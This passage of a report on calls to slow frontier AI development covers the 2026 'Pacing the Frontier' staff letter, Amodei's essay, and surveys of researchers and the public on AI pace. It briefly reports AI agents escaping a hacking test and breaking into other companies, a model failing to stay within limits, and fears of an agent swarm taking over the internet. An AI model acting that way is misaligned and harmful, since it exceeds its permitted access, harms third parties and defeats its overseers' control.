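With the original payoff of 4, racing is worth 4q + (1 − q), or 3q + 1, which is 1 more than slowing however much A trusts B. Only a penalty larger than 1, such as a fine or the loss of a licence, would change A's choice.

The right remedy depends on which outcome the leaders actually prefer. If they would rather slow down together, inspectors may be enough. If each would cheat given the chance, they need a law, but a law in one country doesn't bind rivals in another.

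### The staff letter

This was a theoretical problem for most of the companies' history. Axios traces the change to three disclosures. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 4 June it said that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's code, and called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. On 21 July OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

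A week later, staff at several AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI research might soon be automated, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. The Decoder points out that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

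The number of signatures depends on the day. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, of which 267 were anonymous. The count was 1,224 a day later, and Willison gives 1,324. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduces a comparison with the number of staff each company has on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
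|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

About 4% of the staff at these companies signed the letter within a day. That is a minimum for how many agreed with it, since some people may not have heard of it in time or may have worried about their jobs. The staff totals, which come from LinkedIn, also presumably include many people who do no research. The signatories were unusually senior and included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz noticed only one conspicuous absence, Musk's xAI.

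People signed the letter for very different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear reaction. A colleague who posts as viemccoy looks forward to "a pantheon of artificial superintelligences" and promised his pro-acceleration followers that he would fight any permanent pause. Geoff Penington, another OpenAI researcher, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wished they were harder. Even Daniel Faggella, who wants a worthy successor to humanity, supported the letter.

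Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thought the letter was too mild. It begins by saying that a dramatically better future is possible but "not guaranteed". Soares pointed out that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2–20% and others put it above 90%. He said that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Altman told reporters the next day that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI, and that OpenAI had helped with the wording. But around the same time, he claimed that the singularity had arrived and was "awesome for the world", according to a story linked from 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

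### Amodei's essay and the replies

The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also urged the companies to slow down together, in a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They thought this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

On 12 September Amodei went further than the staff letter. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. He gave two reasons, that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had behaved like a fanatical group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

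1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones that each side can verify.

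The evaluators address the case where companies would slow down if they could trust each other. The next step is harder, partly because competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law, so Amodei wants the government's help. He thinks even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk. Amodei, who runs a company building superintelligence, shares this position with Anton, the nurse who wants superintelligence but would like to wait for it.

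Altman agreed the same day and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he also said companies could start without an antitrust exemption or a new law. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Satya Nadella, head of Microsoft, supported the evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control the technology. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres.

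Zuckerberg was the main exception. According to ETV Bharat ("Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns", September 2026), he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had voluntarily delayed a model. That example supports his case only if every company would do the same when a delay was expensive.

### The case for full speed

Donald Trump was the most powerful opponent of pacing. Grech (2026) describes in *Dario Is Right* how Trump first rejected the idea as a gift to China, during a visit to Ireland, and then called it a "sick conspiracy". On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Altman replied that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

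The Chinese state newspaper Global Times also criticized the proposal, calling it an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly. Each side thought a slowdown would help the other because they had different slowdowns in mind. China would catch up if only the United States slowed. An equal slowdown would keep the leading country ahead, so any agreement will have to offer China something better than permanent second place.

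Other opponents worried about who would enforce an agreement. Mowshowitz complains that some people see "international tyranny" in even modest preparations for one. Investors have a more immediate concern, because Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI. A slowdown could therefore make many people poorer, including people who have never bought an AI company's shares directly. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, questioned Amodei's motives.

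None of these objections shows that full speed is safe. Trump's argument about China is the strongest, but it is an argument against a unilateral slowdown, which Amodei had not proposed.

### From late September onwards

According to Reuters (September 2026), in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its given limits in tests. Trump still opposed slowing down. CBS News (September 2026), in "Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue", quotes him as saying that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes".

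On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press describes it as voluntary ("Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development", September 2026). The accord resembles the first step of Amodei's plan but omits the other two steps.

In October Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new AI task force, and Mowshowitz was relieved by the choice. He also reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees and that opponents of pacing had begun to attack anyone connected with AI safety, especially effective altruists.

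Later in the autumn METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, published a report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz reports that in response Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his forecast for an AI that could take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027, and Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, called for a pause. Mowshowitz thought that some people were overreacting, and that the companies had been saying much the same for months.

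The report illustrates how outside evaluators can inform the public about how fast a company is moving but can't make it slow down.

### Are the ideals a cover for money?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's fear is genuine but doesn't think the industry should police itself. He observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. It has had two profitable quarters, is preparing to go public, and claims a potential market of $30 trillion.

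The leaders need enormous sums, and their ideals help to raise them. In February 2025 Altman wrote that an AI model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it. If one step up costs $10 billion, the next might cost $100 billion and the one after that $1 trillion. Investors will pay for this only if each step is worth more than ten times the last, so a company in this position has to promise something vast. Altman claims that the value rises that steeply. He has suggested that ten gigawatts of computing power might cure cancer, and in the same post he calls more computing "the literal key to increasing revenue".

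Money has also gone into politics. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes state AI laws, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges, much of it from Andreessen's firm and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Its first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law. Meta set up its own campaign funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. OpenAI says it would welcome a single federal law, which is a respectable position, but defeating state laws before Congress passes a federal one leaves companies with very few rules.

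The leaders' writing from before they had these interests counts against the simplest form of the charge. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an early and influential paper on alignment, in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. So neither invented his fears to sell a product or to get a law that would hurt competitors. The evidence is thinner for Zuckerberg and Son. Zuckerberg and his wife pledged $3 billion for medical research in 2016, but cures are not the main theme of his letter, and he and Son already had large technology businesses when they began to talk about superintelligence.

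However, a leader's early sincerity is weak evidence of good judgement later. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous can conclude that he should stop or that he should build it first, but only building it can give him a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Amodei opposed a pause in 2023, when Anthropic was behind, and favoured slowing down in 2026, when it was ahead. His explanation, that the models are now worth studying, is plausible but also convenient for Anthropic.

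How convenient a slowdown would be for the leading company depends on the kind of slowdown. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when companies may develop AI above a specified level of ability. The leader would reach that level first and have to wait while its rivals caught up. Amodei proposes limiting the rate of progress, which would let the leader keep its lead. It would be much harder to accuse him of self-interest if he accepted a ceiling that let OpenAI and Google catch up with Anthropic.

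The companies did make real sacrifices in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training for about two weeks in August, shelved a model it could have sold, and put off selling shares to the public. Altman said a sale would be "ill-advised" while people were so worried about safety. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into other companies, and a firm that cared only about lawsuits and its reputation might have done the same.

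Anthropic has given up less. Letting evaluators in is a serious commitment, but it doesn't slow development by itself, and the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that it had also filed a draft of the papers it needs to sell shares. Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" reported in February that the company had weakened its promise to pause if its safeguards fell short. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead, which reflects the same race argument that Anthropic complains about.

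Häggström suspects that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than money does. He was appalled by the end of the January essay, which calls on humanity to win through in its darkest hour and says "We have no time to lose". He worries that a man who sees himself as that sort of hero might launch a superintelligence without asking anyone. The suspicion fits the others at least as well, since Zuckerberg wants Meta to lead the way and Son believes he was born for the task. They may still be right about the benefits, but their wish to be first is a poor basis for deciding when superintelligence should arrive.

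OpenAI's 2018 Charter included a way to separate the two wishes. OpenAI said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI, and promised that if a careful project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. OpenAI has kept competing so far, but if Karpf is right that Anthropic is now ahead, it may soon have to decide whether Anthropic is careful enough to qualify.

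## What surveys of AI researchers show

The best evidence about AI researchers in general comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed them four times since 2016. The company leaders are few and have unusual jobs, and the staff letter of July 2026 counted only people who chose to sign it. The October 2023 AI Impacts survey had the most respondents of the four and asked a question fairly close to whether they want superintelligence sooner.

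### Who answered in 2023

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts e-mailed people who had published in the past year at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It tried 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked. Of those it reached, 2,778 people (15%) replied, and nearly all of them finished the survey.

A response rate of 15% is low but not unusual. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint about the survey, cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and surveys with longer invitation lists tended to have lower rates. It matters more whether the people who answered think differently from those who didn't. The journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) compares the response rates of different groups and reports that most were similar. That is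 reassuring about traits that AI Impacts could look up for everyone it invited, but it could not look up their opinions, so enthusiasts or worriers may still have been keener to reply.

Readers argued about this when the results came out. One commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* calculated that AI Impacts had paid participants $138,000, about $50 each, and thought it would have done better to invite 4,000 people at random and offer them $100 each. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked how large the bias was likely to be. Someone replying under another copy of AI Impacts' announcement argued that a twofold or threefold effect was implausible.

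A smaller effect would still matter. If only 10% of all AI researchers wanted much faster progress, but they were about 1.7 times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up 16% of the respondents, as they did in 2023.

### The question about pace

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked a random subset of its respondents which "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make them feel most optimistic about humanity's future. It told them to assume that any change in speed would affect every project equally, and 675 of them answered. The numbers of people in the rows below are calculated from the percentages.

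| Preferred pace | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% | 32 |
| Somewhat slower | 30% | 202 |
| Current speed | 27% | 182 |
| Somewhat faster | 23% | 154 |
| Much faster | 16% | 105 |

38% wanted AI to speed up and 35% wanted it to slow down. With a sample this size, the 16% could have come out anywhere between about 13% and 18% by chance.

Many company leaders say they hurry because someone worse would otherwise get there first. The instruction about all projects improves the question by excluding that reason, since rivals would speed up or slow down too. People who chose "much faster" should therefore have meant that a faster world would be better, whoever was in the lead.

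Researchers who chose "much faster" were not necessarily saying that they wanted superintelligence, since neither that word nor "singularity" appears in the question. A researcher who trains software to find tumours in scans might choose "much faster" because she wants better scans by 2028, and she might strongly object to being counted as an ally of Nick Land.

Most respondents also thought that superintelligence was a long way off. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is at least as demanding as most definitions of AGI. The combined forecast was a 50% chance that this would be feasible by 2047. AI Impacts asked separately about machines vastly better than humans in every profession, which is close to superintelligence. The median respondent gave that a 10% chance within two years of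 high-level machine intelligence and 60% within thirty. If AI progressed twice as fast for five years and then returned to its old rate, the 2047 date would move to 2042. Few people who choose an answer on that basis can be picturing superintelligence by the end of the decade.

The options are also relative to the speed of progress in October 2023. METR later estimated that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as in the past, so someone who wanted "somewhat faster" progress in 2023 may since have seen a larger increase than they wanted. The same person might now choose "current speed" or "somewhat slower" without having changed their mind.

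For these reasons 16% is probably too high an estimate of how many researchers want superintelligence soon. But the question could also miss some who do. Someone who in 2023 expected superintelligence within ten years at the current speed, and was content with that, would have chosen "current speed". The man in the first section who opposes a pause but wouldn't give anything up to go faster would have chosen it too. If the alternative is a pause, some of the 27% in the middle row count as advocates of speed. Halima, who wants a cure in time for herself, might even have chosen "slower", because AI Impacts asked what would be good for humanity, not for her.

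It is also hard to know how much the answers about pace depend on the wording, because Grace and colleagues report only one version of that question. Elsewhere in the survey, AI Impacts deliberately varied the wording, with large effects. When it asked in how many years high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible, the combined answer was 17 years. When it named the years and asked for the probabilities, the answers implied 34 years. When it asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the estimated date moved from 2047 to 2116, even though occupations consist mostly of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. Asking "Should humanity build superintelligence sooner?" might have produced a very different split.

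### Optimists who don't want to hurry

Respondents also estimated the probabilities of five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". On average, they gave the two good outcomes a combined probability of 52%, the neutral one 21% and the two bad ones a combined 27%. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

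If 68% expected more good than harm and 38% wanted faster progress, then at least about 30% expected more good than harm but did not want to speed up. That is roughly the attitude of Anton, the nurse. The share may be higher, since 30% is the smallest overlap consistent with the two figures.

Their caution fits their other answers. Of all respondents, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, for which the survey's example was human extinction. Even among the 68% who were optimistic on balance, nearly half gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance. The pessimists were similarly unsure, since 59% of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. About 70% of respondents thought society should give safety research a higher priority. A few must therefore have wanted both more safety research and faster progress, which is consistent if the safety research keeps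 up.

Bostrom's model can be used to test whether these people reason as he does. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. At that level, if safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, an immediate launch is best under his model, even with a realistic death rate. Someone who gave 5% and cared only about how long people alive today will live should therefore want the machines as soon as engineers can build them. At least half of the respondents gave 5% or less, but only 38% wanted any acceleration. Some who gave low odds but didn't want acceleration may never have thought about deaths during a delay. Others presumably care about things the model leaves out, such as their unborn grandchildren or their jobs.

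One survey result suggests that many researchers consider the public debate overheated. When AI Impacts asked to what extent people's concerns about future risks came from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". But the question didn't specify which concerns, and a researcher can think that newspapers misunderstand AI and still give extinction a 10% chance for other reasons.

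### Did opinion move?

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian business site, gives the main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). This time 34% wanted faster progress, 29% the current speed and 34% slower progress. (These add up to 97%, slightly too low for rounding to explain.) The share who wanted much slower progress rose from 5% to 9%.

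The people who wanted to speed up had lost their small lead, but these numbers alone are not enough to call that a trend.

If AI Impacts again put the question to about a quarter of its respondents, about 380 people answered it, and the fall from 38% to 34% in the share who wanted faster progress could easily be chance. The rise in "much slower" is less likely to be chance. Since the total who wanted slower progress barely changed, some people who already wanted to slow down probably came to want it more strongly. Portfolio doesn't divide the 34% into "somewhat" and "much" faster, so it gives no figure to compare with the 16% who chose "much faster" in 2023.

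Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% to 10%. The date by which they expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2047 to 2042.

The later sample has two weaknesses. Only 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied, down from 15%. Grace's team also thinks the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences used to draw the sample. If the wish for superintelligence is most common inside those companies, a survey of published researchers will underestimate how common it is. The answers also predate the events of 2026, including the break-in by OpenAI's agents and Amodei's call to slow down.

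### Newer and smaller polls

Cybernews, a technology news site, polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, says that almost four in ten wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. With a sample of 103, the margin of error is more than nine percentage points either way, so the result is compatible with both no change from the 34% of 2024 and a large increase.

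Just under half of these researchers expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 29% expected it to be bad. Yet 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The 2023 results also showed both optimism about the long run and concern about the risks along the way.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. This may be the same poll, with those who want a halt and those who want a slowdown counted together. If it is a different poll, it is the strongest sign so far that researchers have turned against rapid development.

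A survey for the 2025 presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked more directly about pursuing AGI. Of its 475 respondents, 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly, while 77% gave priority to systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. But about 70% opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control AGI. So at least nearly half of respondents opposed a halt without wanting to make AGI the priority. Counting everyone who opposes a pause as wanting superintelligence would misclassify this group.

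### Experts and the public

In April 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a report that compared the views of AI experts and the public. The 1,013 experts lived in the United States and had written for or presented at AI conferences. The most quoted result, given in Portfolio, is that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, against 17% of American adults.

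The gap is large, but it concerns AI of every kind. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which compares its own survey with Pew's, reports that most of Pew's experts expected AI to benefit medical care and the economy. Someone can expect both benefits from software no more intelligent than today's. Pew also found that 56% of its experts worried more about too little government regulation of AI than too much, almost the same share as among the public. An expert who wanted superintelligence as fast as possible would be unlikely to give that answer.

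*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* found much less optimism in both groups. Only 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, and neither group had a majority that expected an overall benefit in any particular area. The two surveys used different samples and questions, so the lower figures don't show that opinion fell between them. In both surveys, people who work on AI were a little over three times as likely as the public to be hopeful, so the direction of the gap seems solid.

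Portfolio mentions a study that put an open question to more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with AI Impacts' findings, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. But it suggests that many researchers think about such outcomes mainly when someone asks. The same may be true of superintelligence. A researcher who ticks "much faster" on a form may not have thought about it recently, and will not necessarily vote, donate or change jobs because of it.

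### How many would welcome replacement?

None of these figures measures successionism, and answers to AI Impacts' 2023 survey would not have revealed it. The survey gives human extinction as its example of an "extremely bad" outcome, so a respondent who would be glad to see machines replace humanity had to either accept that label despite disagreeing with it or count extinction as "extremely good". The separate questions about extinction are only about how likely it is, so Yudkowsky and a successionist could both answer 90%.

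The answers about pace don't show how many respondents were successionists either. The 105 people who chose "much faster" may have included none. The 16% is also not an upper limit, because a successionist who was in no hurry could have chosen any of the other options.

The remaining evidence is people's impressions, such as Faggella's remark about how unusual the audience at his symposium was. Someone who meets a dozen successionists at such an event still can't tell whether 1% or 10% of AI professionals share their view.

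A survey could do better by asking separately whether people would accept the end of humanity if conscious machines flourished afterwards, and whether they would prefer that to a future in which humans carried on. It would also have to guard against careless answers, which matter more when a view is rare. In the Cybernews poll, six researchers (about 6%) said that superintelligence already exists, though some of them may have had an unusual definition in mind. If 2% of AI researchers were successionists, a sample of a hundred would include about two of them, and six people choosing that answer by mistake would outnumber them.

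## What surveys of the public show

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and few think it is developing too slowly. AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. A larger share of AI researchers, 34%, wanted faster progress in AI Impacts' latest survey, though they answered a different question.

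People can be comfortable with how fast AI is developing without wanting it to go faster. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that "the speed doesn't really bother me", but she expects people to overuse AI and grow lazy.

A week earlier, YouGov had polled 2,051 adults for CBS. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. These two views are consistent if China also slows down or is far enough behind, which Amodei and Trump were arguing about that same week.

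### The most direct question

These polls asked about AI in general. The Future of Life Institute, an American think tank, came closer to asking whether people want superintelligence soon when it commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the survey in full. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", defined as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is almost the same as this report's definition of superintelligence, and few other polls define it so carefully.

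Respondents then said how such AI should be developed:

- 30% said never.
- About 34% said only after someone has confirmed that it is safe and controllable.
- 16% gave answers that the pollsters classed as ambiguous.
- 16% were content for development to continue under current conditions, either through normal business processes or "as quickly as possible".

In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), only 5% of respondents, about 100 people, chose "as quickly as possible". The margin of sampling error for that figure is about one percentage point either way.

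The Institute campaigns against superintelligence. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and three days after publishing the survey it released a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed that it could be built safely. The Institute's summary of the poll is a little slanted. It reports that only 5% support the "status quo of fast, unregulated development", but the people who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes are presumably content with the status quo too, so 16% is the fairer figure.

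The descriptions that respondents read are fairly balanced. They mention both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and respondents rated six benefits and six risks. But they also say that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which gave respondents who believed it more reason to be afraid. Most researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey thought such a quick jump unlikely.

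The answer options are probably more slanted than the descriptions. Almost anyone would want a dangerous machine proven safe first, and the two answers in favour of development, as Bryson Gillette summarises them, include no safeguards. Anton, the nurse who wants superintelligence after more safety research, would have chosen to wait for proof. That would put him among the 64% whom the Institute presents as unhappy with the companies' race, although he hopes superintelligence gets built. Someone who followed Bostrom's model and would launch at a 19% risk had no suitable answer, because he wants neither to wait for proof of safety nor to launch as early as possible.

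The 30% who said "never" are stronger evidence of opposition because they could have chosen to wait for proof instead. An older poll shows how much that option matters. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* describes a September 2023 survey of 1,118 voters, in which 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. In the 2025 survey, a similar share (64%) opposed building it under current conditions, but more than half of those opponents would accept it if it were safe.

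### How the wording changes the answer

Pollsters usually get the smallest figures when they ask whether AI is moving too slowly. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 2% of the 5,119 adults surveyed in February said "too slowly". YouGov (2026) found 1% in a poll for the Economist that ended on 1 June and 2% in another poll three weeks earlier. In 2023, the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey found 2.5%.

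Other questions produce much more apparent support. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, two in ten voters preferred rapid advancement when the question mentioned staying ahead of countries like China. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey by the research firm Public First in which 23% of Americans thought that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. In 2023, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that polls voters on AI regulation, found 8% or 15% in favour of speeding up AI development, depending on how it worded the question.

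| Date | Poll | Answer closest to wanting speed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | AP-NORC, in Labow | AI in the US is developing too slowly | 8% |
| May–June 2026 | YouGov | AI is advancing too slowly | 1% |
| February 2026 | Pew Research Center | AI is advancing too slowly | 2% |
| December 2025 | Fox News | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 20% |
| September–October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Develop superhuman AI as quickly as possible | 5% |
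| May 2024 (history) | Public First, in Dupont and colleagues | Trying to create a superintelligence is a good idea | 23% |
| 2023 (history) | AI Policy Institute | Speed up the development of AI | 8% or 15% |
| 2023 (history) | AIMS | AI development is too slow | 2.5% |

The 23% is high partly because the question leaves out timing, so people could agree whether or not they wanted superintelligence soon. In the same survey, only a small minority wanted to accelerate advanced AI, while about a third preferred the current pace and about a third wanted to slow down. In addition, 44% of respondents said they had not known that leading laboratories were trying to build a superintelligence, so they may have formed their opinions during the interview, and those opinions may not last.

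Mentioning China raises support for speed more than anything else does. Public First also asked people to choose between staying at the technological frontier by developing new systems rapidly and developing AI responsibly even if China took the lead. 43% chose the frontier and 35% chose responsibility. That is twice the support for speed in the Fox News poll, probably because the Fox News question let people choose caution without agreeing to come second. Judging from the reasons that Dupont and colleagues quote, most of those who chose the frontier were afraid of other countries. One man, who wrote "Don't want China ahead in anything," might also support a halt by both the United States and China.

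Question wording can also inflate support for slowing down. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports that 77% of adults wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". Some people who would like more speed may have agreed because they want companies to get it right. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) collects many polls, including one from 2023 in which 72% of voters preferred to slow down, and that poll is less open to this objection.

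AP-NORC's 8% is harder to explain, since Pew and YouGov found 1% or 2%. The gap is too large to be chance. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did, but leaving them out raises Pew's figure only from 2% to 2.4%. AP-NORC asked about AI "in the U.S.", which may have made some people think of rival countries, though this is a guess. The gap is a reason not to take any of these small percentages too literally.

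Possibly none of the people who said AI was advancing "too slowly" were thinking of superintelligence. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or something from science fiction. Someone tired of a chatbot's mistakes could reasonably answer "too slowly", and a call-centre worker who fears for her job could answer "too quickly" without having any opinion about superintelligence.

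Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a slight majority of respondents thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. The result doesn't show whether they welcomed that pace or feared it.

The public has also become more wary of AI since the older polls. In the 2023 AIMS survey, about half of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, compared with nearly two-thirds in most of the 2026 polls. Different organisations ran these polls, so part of the rise may come from their methods. Enthusiasm was already low, so it had less room to fall. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked the same question about AI in daily life every year, and the share who felt more excited than concerned was 11% in 2024, 10% in 2025 and 9% in June 2026, though each of these changes is small enough to be chance.

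### Who the supporters are

The 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute has the most detailed profile of people who are content with the way companies are developing superhuman AI. They made up 16% of the sample, or about 320 people. Two-thirds were men, 39% were aged 18 to 34, and 47% were Republicans. They were also more likely than other adults to be Black, to live in a big city and to use AI every day. If the sample was about half men and half women, roughly 21% of the men and 11% of the women were content.

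They were much more likely than average to work in technology, but only 22% did, so most of them have no professional stake in AI. They also don't all want speed, because the group includes everyone who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes. The 5% who wanted it as quickly as possible fit the subject of this report better, but Bryson Gillette doesn't describe them separately, and a profile of about 100 people would have a margin of error of ten percentage points.

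The report also gives two different figures for a similar group, people who were content with the development of expert-level AI, which performs as well as skilled humans. The summary puts them at "just under 1-in-10", but two later pages put them at 17%. The definition is the same for both figures, and the report doesn't explain the difference. The 17% is more likely to be right because it appears twice and comes with a breakdown, but the inconsistency is some reason to be less confident in the report's other figures.

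Support for "unrestricted development" was highest among people who said they worked in AI or machine learning, at 52%, compared with 39% among technology workers in general. The industry may be out of step with everybody else, but the 52% figure is weak evidence of that.

The first is that the group was probably small, since few American adults work in AI. If they were 3% of the sample, there would have been 60 of them, and the margin of error would be about 13 points. The true share could then be anywhere from 39% to 65%.

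Respondents also rated several approaches and could support as many as they liked. Among the AI workers, three kinds of regulation were more popular than no restrictions, and "heavily regulated development" was the most popular. More than half of these workers supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both. They may have been agreeing with whatever sounded reasonable.

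Careless answers may also have inflated the 5%. If one respondent in ten ticked one of five answers at random, 2% of the sample would have chosen "as quickly as possible" by chance. Pew has found that young people are especially likely to give bogus answers in online polls that anyone can sign up for. In one experiment, 12% of respondents under 30 claimed to hold a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Bryson Gillette says it selected its respondents at random, which should reduce the problem. But it recruited them by text message and from an online panel, and some may have rushed through the survey for the reward.

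What people know about AI seems to matter to their views on superhuman AI. Respondents who rated their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert were more often content with its development. Those who scored highest on a test of what AI can already do were less often content (13%, against 23% of those who scored lowest). But the test partly picks out people who were already worried, because it included questions about whether AI can deceive people and whether it can act to avoid being shut down, and someone who follows the warnings about AI would know the answers. The survey is therefore a poor guide to whether knowing more about AI makes people more cautious, or whether overestimating their knowledge makes them less so.

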